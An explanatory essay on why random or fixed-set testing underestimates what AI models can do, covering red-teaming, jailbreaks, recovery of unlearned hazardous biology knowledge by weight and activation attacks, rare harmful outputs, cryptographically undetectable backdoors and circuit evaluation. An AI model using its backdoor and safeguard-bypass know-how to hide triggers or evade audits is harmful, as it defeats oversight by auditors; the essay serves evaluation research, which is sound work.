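# Why non-adversarial search underestimates what an AI model contains

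## What does it mean to search a model, and what can a search prove?

Training gives an AI language model knowledge and abilities that nobody wrote into it or has fully listed. To learn what is there, developers, government institutes and outside researchers question the model, try to provoke it into misbehaving, retrain it slightly to see what appears, and trace its internal calculations. Each of these is a *search*, meaning a procedure that tries inputs, settings or changes to a model to find a behaviour, capability or mechanism.

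Companies and regulators rely on the results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often assume that a model which shows no sign of a dangerous capability under evaluation probably cannot do harm with it. An argument that a model is safe to deploy because it lacks a dangerous capability is called an *inability argument*. It can be no stronger than the search it is based on.

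### A function too large to check

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of *tokens* and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary (Harding and Sharadin, 2024, *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*). Tokens are words or fragments of words. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token, adds it to the list and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. The *prompt* is the text that goes in. The *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training has adjusted and that determine how the function behaves. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the function computes between a prompt and its output, so they change with every prompt while the weights stay the same.

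Nobody can check such a function input by input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ such strings, against a usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ particles. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens. Nor can researchers, in general, read the answer off the weights. They have worked out how networks do some simple tasks, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call scaling up that kind of analysis an open challenge. So every statement about what a model knows or cannot do rests on a search of a very small part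 of what one could try.

In an imaginary example, someone types "What is 23 + 34?" into a small model, and it returns 61. When they put three solved sums in front of the question, it returns 57. They then apply *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, here five hundred sums with their answers. The model now gets nearly every two-digit sum right, including sums outside the five hundred. Could it already add when it returned 61?

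### Space, budget, feedback, and the test for success

Four things describe any search. The *space* is what the searcher varies, which may be the prompt, a setting such as the *token budget* (the amount of text the model may read and write while attempting one task), the activations, or the weights. The *budget* is how many tries or how much computation the searcher can use. *Feedback* is what the searcher learns from one try and uses to choose the next. It may be a score, a person's judgement, or a gradient, which gives how a small change to each number would change the score. The *test for success* is the rule for what counts as a find. Here are some ways to look for addition in the small model, with invented budgets.

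| Search | Space | Budget | Feedback | Test for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of plainly worded sums | Prompts | 200 sums, one try each | None | Share of right answers |
| The same list, with room to write out the working | Token budget | 200 sums, up to 1,000 tokens each | None | Share of right answers |
| Many sets of solved examples, keeping the best set | Prompts | 50 sets | Score on practice sums | Share right on sums held back |
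| A nudge to the activations, tuned step by step | Activations | 100 steps | Gradient | Share right on sums held back |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 500 sums | Gradient | Share right on sums outside the training set |

The feedback column separates the strong searches from the weak ones. An *optimised search* uses earlier results to steer towards its target, while a *non-adversarial search*, usually a fixed test set or random sampling, does not. An optimised search is also an *adaptive attack* if its designer knows which defence the model has and builds the search around it. Size alone does not change a search's type. A million random samples are still a non-adversarial search, but a person who tries ten prompts and rewords each based on the last reply is running an optimised one.

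A score therefore depends on both the model and the search. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that changing the procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling method changes the measured rate of harmful output even though the model stays the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim is a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers got the model to perform. By that standard, "the model gets 23 + 34 wrong" is incomplete without a description of how the testers got the answer.

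An auditor's access to a model limits which of these searches they can run. Casper and colleagues describe levels of access with terms from software testing. *Black-box access* lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* also gives them the weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. *Grey-box access* is partial, for instance to the probabilities of the output tokens. With black-box access, an auditor can run test sets, write attacks by hand, and run optimised searches that need only outputs. They cannot inspect or change the activations, and they can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that as a service.

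Black-box testing has the advantage that its results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on audit access, observes. White-box results may not, since a behaviour that appears only after someone edits the activations may be impossible for users to produce by prompting. How much that matters depends on who has access to the weights. If they are free to download, anyone can make such edits.

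### What people search for

Four lines of work, with rather different aims, all fit this description.

In *circuit discovery*, researchers look for a mechanism called a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components said to carry out one task. They switch components off, or overwrite their activations, and observe the effect on the output. In the small model, the circuit would be the few components that do the adding.

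*Capability evaluation* measures how well a model can perform, often using a benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. *Elicitation* is the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can. Putting worked examples in the prompt is a form of elicitation that takes little effort.

*Unlearning* means altering a trained model so that it no longer has particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Someone then searches the model by trying to recover that knowledge. If a modest effort succeeds, the alteration hid the knowledge without removing it.

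In *red-teaming*, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, dedicated people or teams search for a system's vulnerabilities and its potential for misuse, often using inputs that induce behaviour the developer does not want. A typical finding is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

### Why a find proves more than a failure to find

One good demonstration is enough to show that a model can add two-digit numbers under some conditions, but showing that it cannot do so under any conditions would require testing every condition, which nobody can do. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a success as conclusive evidence that the capability is present, and as a *lower bound*, meaning that the model can do at least this much and may be able to do more. They do not think evaluations can set an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has got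 the best out of a model. Another prompt, better software around the model or a round of fine-tuning may succeed where earlier attempts failed. In the example, relying on the plain question would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Kaur expresses the asymmetry in odds, comparing the hypothesis that a model can produce the output under some procedure with the hypothesis that it cannot under any. If a procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, a reproduced find multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by a hundred. A search that finds nothing barely changes the odds, however many prompts the tester has tried, as long as the behaviour is rare.

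Experiments by Che and colleagues show how misleading it can be when a search finds nothing. They started with one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. After treatment with one of the better unlearning methods, it scored 0.26, about what guessing would give. They then tried five kinds of attack through the prompt, and the best raised the score only to 0.28. The best attack on the model's weights or activations raised it to 0.66. An auditor with only black-box access might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

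A failed search can be evidence that a model lacks what was searched for. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the search would succeed if the thing were there and how often it would appear to succeed if it weren't. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that draws harmful output from a high-risk model nine times in ten and from an acceptable model one time in ten. One failed run of that campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. But these rates are invented, and an evaluator facing a new model and a new danger seldom has real ones. If an attack works equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure gives the evaluator no evidence about which kind the model is, even if its success rate is very high.

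White-box methods offer another kind of evidence for absence. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But training a classifier is itself a search, and a better classifier might find a signal that the first one missed.

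A successful search is also limited in what it can prove. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that answers 60 per cent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It can be expected to score about the same on similar questions, but real tasks do not come from the test set. A single success can also be luck. A model that picked two-digit numbers at random would pick 57 about once in ninety tries, so it would almost certainly pass a test that required one correct answer in a thousand tries.

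### When does a model "contain" something?

Here, a model *contains* a behaviour if some search can bring out the behaviour without supplying it. The definition must exclude a model that only guesses correctly by luck, but include one that needs to see a few solved examples first.

A claim that "some search" can find a behaviour needs a stated search budget. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) explain that a language model gives some probability to a huge range of token sequences, so "could produce it" is true of nearly anything. They propose asking what a model can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. Some behaviours appear under ordinary use, and others are rare but can be reached by repeated sampling. Still others require a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not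 reliably get through. Which behaviours count as practically reachable depends on the budget, and Li and Liu offer no single way to measure it.

The other condition, that the search must not supply the behaviour, is harder to check. Harding and Sharadin give a crude example of a violation, in which a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding. To detect this, they propose varying the question. If 23 is changed to 24, a model that is adding will return 58, and if the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus", it will still return 57. The prompt with three solved sums should pass this test, but the prompt that dictates the answer fails it. Che and colleagues guard against the same problem by requiring each attack to work across all questions, which makes it hard for the attack to contain the answer to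 any one of them.

These checks do not always work. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some abilities, such as translation, any change to the input changes the task. They also concede that it is often unclear how much rewording is needed to rule out a memorised answer.

Fine-tuning raises a deeper difficulty because it changes the weights, and Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights. Strictly speaking, the model that adds well after fine-tuning is a different model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original. Correct answers to new sums show that it has learned more than a list of answers, but they don't show when it learned to add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look exactly alike before fine-tuning starts.

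Donoway and colleagues propose to estimate how much generally useful information training moves from the examples into the weights. For each training example in order, they record the model's prediction error before training on it, then subtract the finished model's error on fresh examples. The sum of these differences is the estimate, in bits. Training should need little data to bring out an ability the model already has, and more to teach a new one. The measure still needs interpretation, because in their toy models a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule, and early gains can come from learning the format of the answers rather than the skill. For example, five hundred sums might have taught the small model to add, or only to answer such questions with a number.

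## Why does random sampling miss what an optimised search finds?

Suppose a tester tries 200 ways of wording an addition question, and with the best of them the model gets 40 per cent of the sums right. The best of all possible wordings must do at least as well, because those 200 are among them. In general, if A is the part of a space that someone has searched and B is the whole space, then

highest score in A ≤ highest score in B.

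If the scores are accurate, a search for a model's best performance or worst behaviour can err only by underestimating it. (If the scores are noisy, the best of many tries may be partly luck.) The average score on 200 random wordings, by contrast, may be above or below the true average, and such errors tend to cancel as the sample grows. Errors in a maximum are all underestimates, so they don't cancel. If ten testers report ten different maxima, the highest is closest to the truth, and averaging them gives a worse estimate.

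Random sampling estimates an average well, but it does poorly at finding a maximum when very few inputs score highly.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Let p be the probability that a model misbehaves in one test. In n independent tests it behaves well every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and the developer runs 10,000 tests, that chance is about 1 per cent. If the public then uses the model 100 million times, it will misbehave about 100 times.

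The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate p after n clean tests. The limit is the value of p at which n clean tests in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*: after n tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

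| Tests run | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour | Upper limit on the failure rate if all tests are clean | Failures in 100 million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

Drug-safety specialists use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. Likewise, if an automatic judge misses half of an AI model's harmful answers, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.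 Predicting failures rarer than the limit from a small sample takes further assumptions.

When a failure would be very harmful, the number of random tests needed soon becomes impractical. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car maker for which a single crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the maker would need 300 million miles of test driving without a crash to be confident of that.

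### Rare behaviours and untested spaces

A search can miss a behaviour because the behaviour is rare in the space searched or lies outside it. Taking more random samples from that space will eventually find a rare behaviour, but not one outside the space.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 answers to each request, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Nothing steered the sampling towards harmful answers, so these answers were merely rare in the models'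 ordinary output.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63 per cent of requests to a model that never gave a harmful answer. The size of the increase is therefore less certain than its direction.

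They also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer the original wording harmfully about once in eight million tries, and the worst rewording 28 per cent of the time. Ten thousand harmless answers to the original would have put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the risk for that wording, but no bound on the risk for the rewording. Testing only with prompts can leave an even larger space untested, as in the unlearning experiments of Che and colleagues, where attacks on the weights or activations recovered biology knowledge that no prompt had.

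The mix of inputs can also change after testing. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs that are rare in training may become much more common in use, especially if someone chooses them on purpose. The 3/n limit applies only to the mix that the tester sampled.

### An experiment with simulated cars and robots

Measuring what steering alone contributes requires keeping the search space fixed and changing only the search method. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did this in simulators with two kinds of AI agent, testing five of each. One kind drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a randomly chosen standing pose and failed if it fell over. Each run, on one track or from one starting pose, is called an *episode*.

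Random testing drew tracks or poses until the agent failed. The optimised search used a failure predictor, a small neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. Before each episode, the search drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, ran the predictor on all of them, and tested the agent only on the one with the highest estimate. Running the predictor takes much less computation than running the simulator.

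The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough of its falls to train the predictor would have taken far longer than training the agent did. Uesato and colleagues instead used records from the agent's training, when earlier and weaker versions had failed more often. They assumed that these versions failed in ways related to the failures of the finished agent. The predictor's probabilities did not have to be accurate, because the search needed only a rough ranking of starts from safe to dangerous.

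| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a first failure, random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Episodes to a first failure, optimised search | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Median reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

The table gives the expected number of episodes for the median agent, with the range over all five in brackets. Training a humanoid agent took just under 300,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 random episodes with the median agent would still have had about a 1 in 15 chance of never seeing it fall, and a tester who stopped at 10,000 would probably have concluded that it never fell.

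The savings in hours were smaller. Including the time to train the predictor, the optimised search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where it cut the time from 77 hours to a little over one. Steering the search more strongly, by choosing from ten times as many candidates, lowered the medians to 3 and 11 episodes. Choosing from a tenth as many raised them to 23 and 173.

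Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starts that had led to failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, which is better than random testing but far worse than the predictor. For one agent, it found no failures. An agent can learn to cope with the particular poses it has fallen from but keep its other weaknesses, so it can pass a test based on a fixed list of old failures and still fail in other cases.

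The comparison is unusually clean because both searches drew from the same distribution of starts and the simulator determined what counted as a failure. The case also favours optimised search, because there was a long record of related failures from earlier versions of the agents. If a finished agent failed in a way that none of its earlier versions had, the predictor would have had nothing to learn from. The exact ratios apply only to these ten agents and shouldn't be carried over to language models.

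### How to get an honest rate from a biased search

A search that concentrates on dangerous starts produces far more failures than ordinary use would. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each failure from start x by u(x)/s(x), where u(x) is the probability of x in ordinary use and s(x) is the probability that the search picks it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes.

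Suppose one pose in a thousand is awkward, and the agent falls from 1 per cent of awkward poses and never from the others. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who picks awkward poses half the time picks them 500 times as often as they occur, and sees a fall about once in 200 episodes. To correct for this, the tester counts each fall as 1/500 of a fall, which gives the true rate: 1/200 × 1/500 is one in 100,000.

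In the method of Uesato and colleagues, the tester draws a start at random and keeps it with a probability that rises with its predicted risk. If the predictions are exact, the best probability to use is the square root of the risk. The estimate is unbiased (right on average) if the search has some chance of picking every start from which the agent can fail. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

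To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time, random testing needed 11,000 episodes for driving and 510,000 for the humanoid, while importance sampling needed 750 and 15,000. These savings are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because estimating a rate means accounting for every kind of failure. Still, when Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Selecting by importance sampling gave a version more than three times as reliable as selecting by random testing would have.

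A method that is right on average can still give a badly wrong estimate on a particular run. Suppose the search almost never visits one common kind of failure. Most estimates will then omit it and be too low, but occasionally the search will find it, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this *under-coverage* in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. It is hard to notice because the failures the search did find may all have similar weights, which makes the estimate look reliable.

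Wu and Hilton have since applied importance sampling to very small language models, of one to four layers, to estimate how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They established the true rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about four billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. The methods that used gradients to search for promising inputs gave the best estimates.

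Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and looked for rare answers. They altered the activations to make a version of the model that misbehaves more readily, sampled from that version, and reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling. Yang and colleagues made the misbehaving version by changing the weights. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, they report an average efficiency gain of more than 800-fold over random sampling, including the computation used to build the altered model. The events in that test were simple, such as the presence of particular tokens, which made it possible to check the answers.

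### When a search has nothing to steer by

A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million settings. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries. The thief may need all million if the lock gives no sign until all six digits are right, and no clever order helps, because a setting with five correct digits looks the same as one with none.

When failures are rare, recording only whether each trial failed gives a search almost no guidance, since nearly every entry is no. In the car and humanoid experiment, the weaker agents supplied the missing feedback. Yang and colleagues use a separate score that rises with partial progress. One of their examples is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A search could favour any output containing a delete command, whether or not the agent had the permissions.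 Many of the outputs it found would be harmless, but the tester can discard those. It is more dangerous if the score leaves out one route to the failure, because the search will then neglect that route too.

Experiments with *backdoors*, hidden triggers that switch a model to behaviour chosen by an attacker, show that the feedback guiding a search runs out gradually. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained language models to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained all of several secret strings. He then ran an existing method that searches for triggers by steering towards that reply, and trained a second model on the results to recognise the trigger rule. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correctly labelled examples from the start. With three to eight, it generally needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs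 failed within the budget of 10,000 examples.

In the most extreme cases, a search gets no usable feedback. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Even a slight change to the input changes the whole string, so nobody can feasibly search for an input that gives a particular output. Yet someone who understands the mechanism can estimate the probability of that output, which no search could do, by treating the function as random. The estimate is about one in 2²⁵⁶.

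### Backdoors that no efficient search can detect

An attacker can build the same difficulty into a model on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but the firm has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some settings the bank cannot detect the backdoor efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

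Their result for black-box access applies to any classifier. It assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography needs the same assumption, and it is enough to build *digital signatures*, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a signature check to the classifier. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the check determines the decision. Otherwise the classifier works as before. An efficient inspector who can only submit applications and see decisions cannot tell the altered classifier from the original, or find an application on which they differ. An inspector who reads the code cannot find such an application either, but may well notice the signature check.

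In the white-box result, an inspector who can see all the weights and the training data still cannot efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor. But this theorem covers a much narrower class of models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer trained using random Fourier features, a method that sets the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. The dishonest firm follows the method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, under a different hardness assumption.

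The lattice assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the attack exploits the special algebraic structure of some lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured ones. The theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so the attack does not undermine it.

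Both theorems concern backdoors that someone plants deliberately, and neither implies that ordinary training produces undetectable ones by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept because most networks go through further training after their random start, and they leave open whether the backdoor would survive it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that later work has extended white-box undetectability to some language models, but only with a much stronger cryptographic assumption.

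Whether a defender can reconstruct a backdoor's trigger rule also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Kaneko proves that if the rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, it cannot be both effective and impossible to reconstruct. If the backdoor works, the model has learned the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's models followed a simple secret rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule depended on a full random key, neither did better than chance. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the attacker alters the model directly or tampers with its random numbers. Kaneko's defender also starts with labelled examples of the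 trigger, which an auditor whose search has found nothing lacks.

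## What do average-case tests of circuits miss?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how closely it matches the full model on average over prompts of one kind. That average can be good even if the circuit fails badly on some of the prompts. It also doesn't show whether other parts of the model can do the same task. Two studies of one well-known circuit looked for these problems, one by steering a search towards them and the other by taking a very large sample and keeping the worst cases.

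### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time.

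GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal along one path at a time to see which heads affected the answer, and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and heads called *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

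To test a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the model and see whether the circuit can still do the task. Setting all the other activations to zero may give the circuit inputs it never receives in normal use. *Mean ablation* instead gives each switched-off component its average activation over many prompts. *Resample ablation* gives it its activation on one other prompt, such as a sentence with different names. Both methods are meant to remove the information that matters for the task while keeping the signals realistic. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that contained three unrelated names.

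They measured performance by the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the parts in X are working normally, M the full model and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- *Faithfulness* means that F(C) is close to F(M). The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87 per cent of the model's performance.
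- *Completeness* means that the circuit and the model stay close when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small.
- *Minimality* means that the circuit has no idle parts. For each head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head passed, though some changed the score by only about 1 per cent of the model's total.

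Completeness is needed because a model can have redundant parts. Suppose a model contains two circuits that each find the right name, and it answers correctly if either one works. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but would explain only half of the mechanism. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues switched off its three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit.

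### Random removals and greedy removals

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues first tried ten random sets, and then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. In every case the circuit and the model stayed close, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

They then built sets with a greedy search, adding one head at a time. At each step, they drew ten of the remaining heads at random, tried removing each, and added the one whose removal had the largest effect. This produced sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. (The faithfulness figure is also 87 per cent, by coincidence.) One of the sets had only five heads, from three different classes, so testing one class at a time could not have found it.

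The greedy search also changed how the full circuit compared with a simpler one that left out the backup name movers and several other heads. Tests with random sets and whole classes of heads had easily shown that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so the full circuit looked much better. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both.

This is direct evidence that steering can find a failure that a small random sample misses, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from steering. Each greedy step tried as many removals as the whole random test, so the greedy search also tried more removals overall. The simulated-car experiment of Uesato and colleagues separated the effect of steering from the effect of extra trials more cleanly, because it counted the episodes each method needed.

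Removing an unusual combination of heads puts the model in a state that it never enters in ordinary use, and backup heads may become important only in that state. A large gap therefore proves that the circuit does not fully explain how the model can do the task, but the circuit may still be a good account of how the model normally does it.

### A million pairs of prompts

Varying the prompts without changing a circuit's heads can show how the circuit fails in ordinary use. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this method to three published circuits. The first is the IOI circuit. The second is for a *greater-than* task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third is for a *docstring* task, in which a small four-layer model reads a Python function and predicts which of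 its parameters the documentation should describe next.

They used resample ablation, so each test needed a pair of prompts, one for the circuit to complete and one to supply the replacement activations. They compared the outputs by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model gives token t the probability M(t) and the circuit gives it C(t), the divergence is

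D(M‖C) = Σ M(t) · ln( M(t) / C(t) ),

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and large when the circuit gives very little probability to tokens that the model considers likely. For example, suppose the model gives Mary 90 per cent and John 10 per cent. A circuit that gives each name 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.37, and a circuit that gives Mary 1 per cent and John 99 per cent has a divergence of 3.8.

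For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts to make a million pairs. In their main test, any prompt could go with any replacement, so the two IOI sentences could differ in place and object as well as names. They also ran a less demanding test on *matched* pairs, as in the original work on each circuit. In matched IOI pairs, only the names differ.

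| Task | Any pair: mean | Any pair: worst | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With unrestricted pairs, the worst divergence was about three times the mean. With matched pairs, it was 15 times the mean for IOI and about 7 times for the other two tasks. The average therefore understates the worst case more in the matched-pair test, which is gentler and makes the circuits look much better. For IOI, 99 per cent of matched pairs had a divergence below 2.5, but the worst had 8.83.

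The figures for unrestricted pairs need some caution because they do not fit all the outputs the paper lists beside them. A divergence of 5 or more should mean that the circuit typically gives the model's answers less than a hundredth of the probability the model gives them. Yet in the worst greater-than pair, the circuit and the model rank the same year first with nearly the same score, and in two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit still ranks the right name first. The outputs listed for matched pairs do not conflict with their figures in this way.

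The matched IOI failures are also easy to interpret. In the ten worst pairs on the paper's list, the model chose the right name and the circuit chose the giver, as if John had given the drink to John. Eight of the ten sentences were about a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. The unrestricted pairs give this some support, since the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace", but it sometimes did badly on other objects too. All ten sentences also said that the two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere, so the wording may have contributed.

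For the docstring task, seven of the ten worst unrestricted pairs shared one replacement prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the function it was completing had no such parameter. The greater-than circuit did worst when the starting year was late in the century, such as 1694, and the replacement year was very early, such as 1601. Few completions are correct for the first prompt and nearly all are correct for the second, so one would expect a large divergence. Even in its ten worst cases, this circuit's top answer matched the model's.

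### What a sample can say about the tail

For *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew prompts at random and reported the worst results as well as the average. The search was therefore non-adversarial, despite the paper's title. The IOI sentences mentioned only eight different objects. A search that changed the names, objects and wording in response to the scores might find worse cases, so the worst divergences in the table are lower bounds on the true maximum.

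The paper does give a formula for how many random pairs are enough to put a ceiling on most of the distribution. Suppose a tester wants a value that 99 per cent of pairs stay below. They draw n independent pairs, sort them by divergence, and read off the value slightly more than 99 per cent of the way up the list. This ceiling is too low only if too many of the n pairs happen to fall below the true 99th percentile. Each pair does so with probability 0.99, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. For a general percentile p and a safety margin ε,

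P(the ceiling holds) = P( Y ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1 ), where Y ~ Binomial(n, p)

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 pairs give 95 per cent confidence in a ceiling for the 99th percentile. A ceiling for the 99.9th percentile takes 31,236 pairs if the tester wants 99.9 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.05 points.

The formula assumes independent draws, but the million unrestricted pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacements. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting them as only 1,000 samples, which gives 93 per cent confidence for the 99th percentile. Like the rule of three, the formula limits how common bad cases are under the tester's mix of prompts, but not how bad the remaining 1 per cent can be.

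### Other prompts, other circuits

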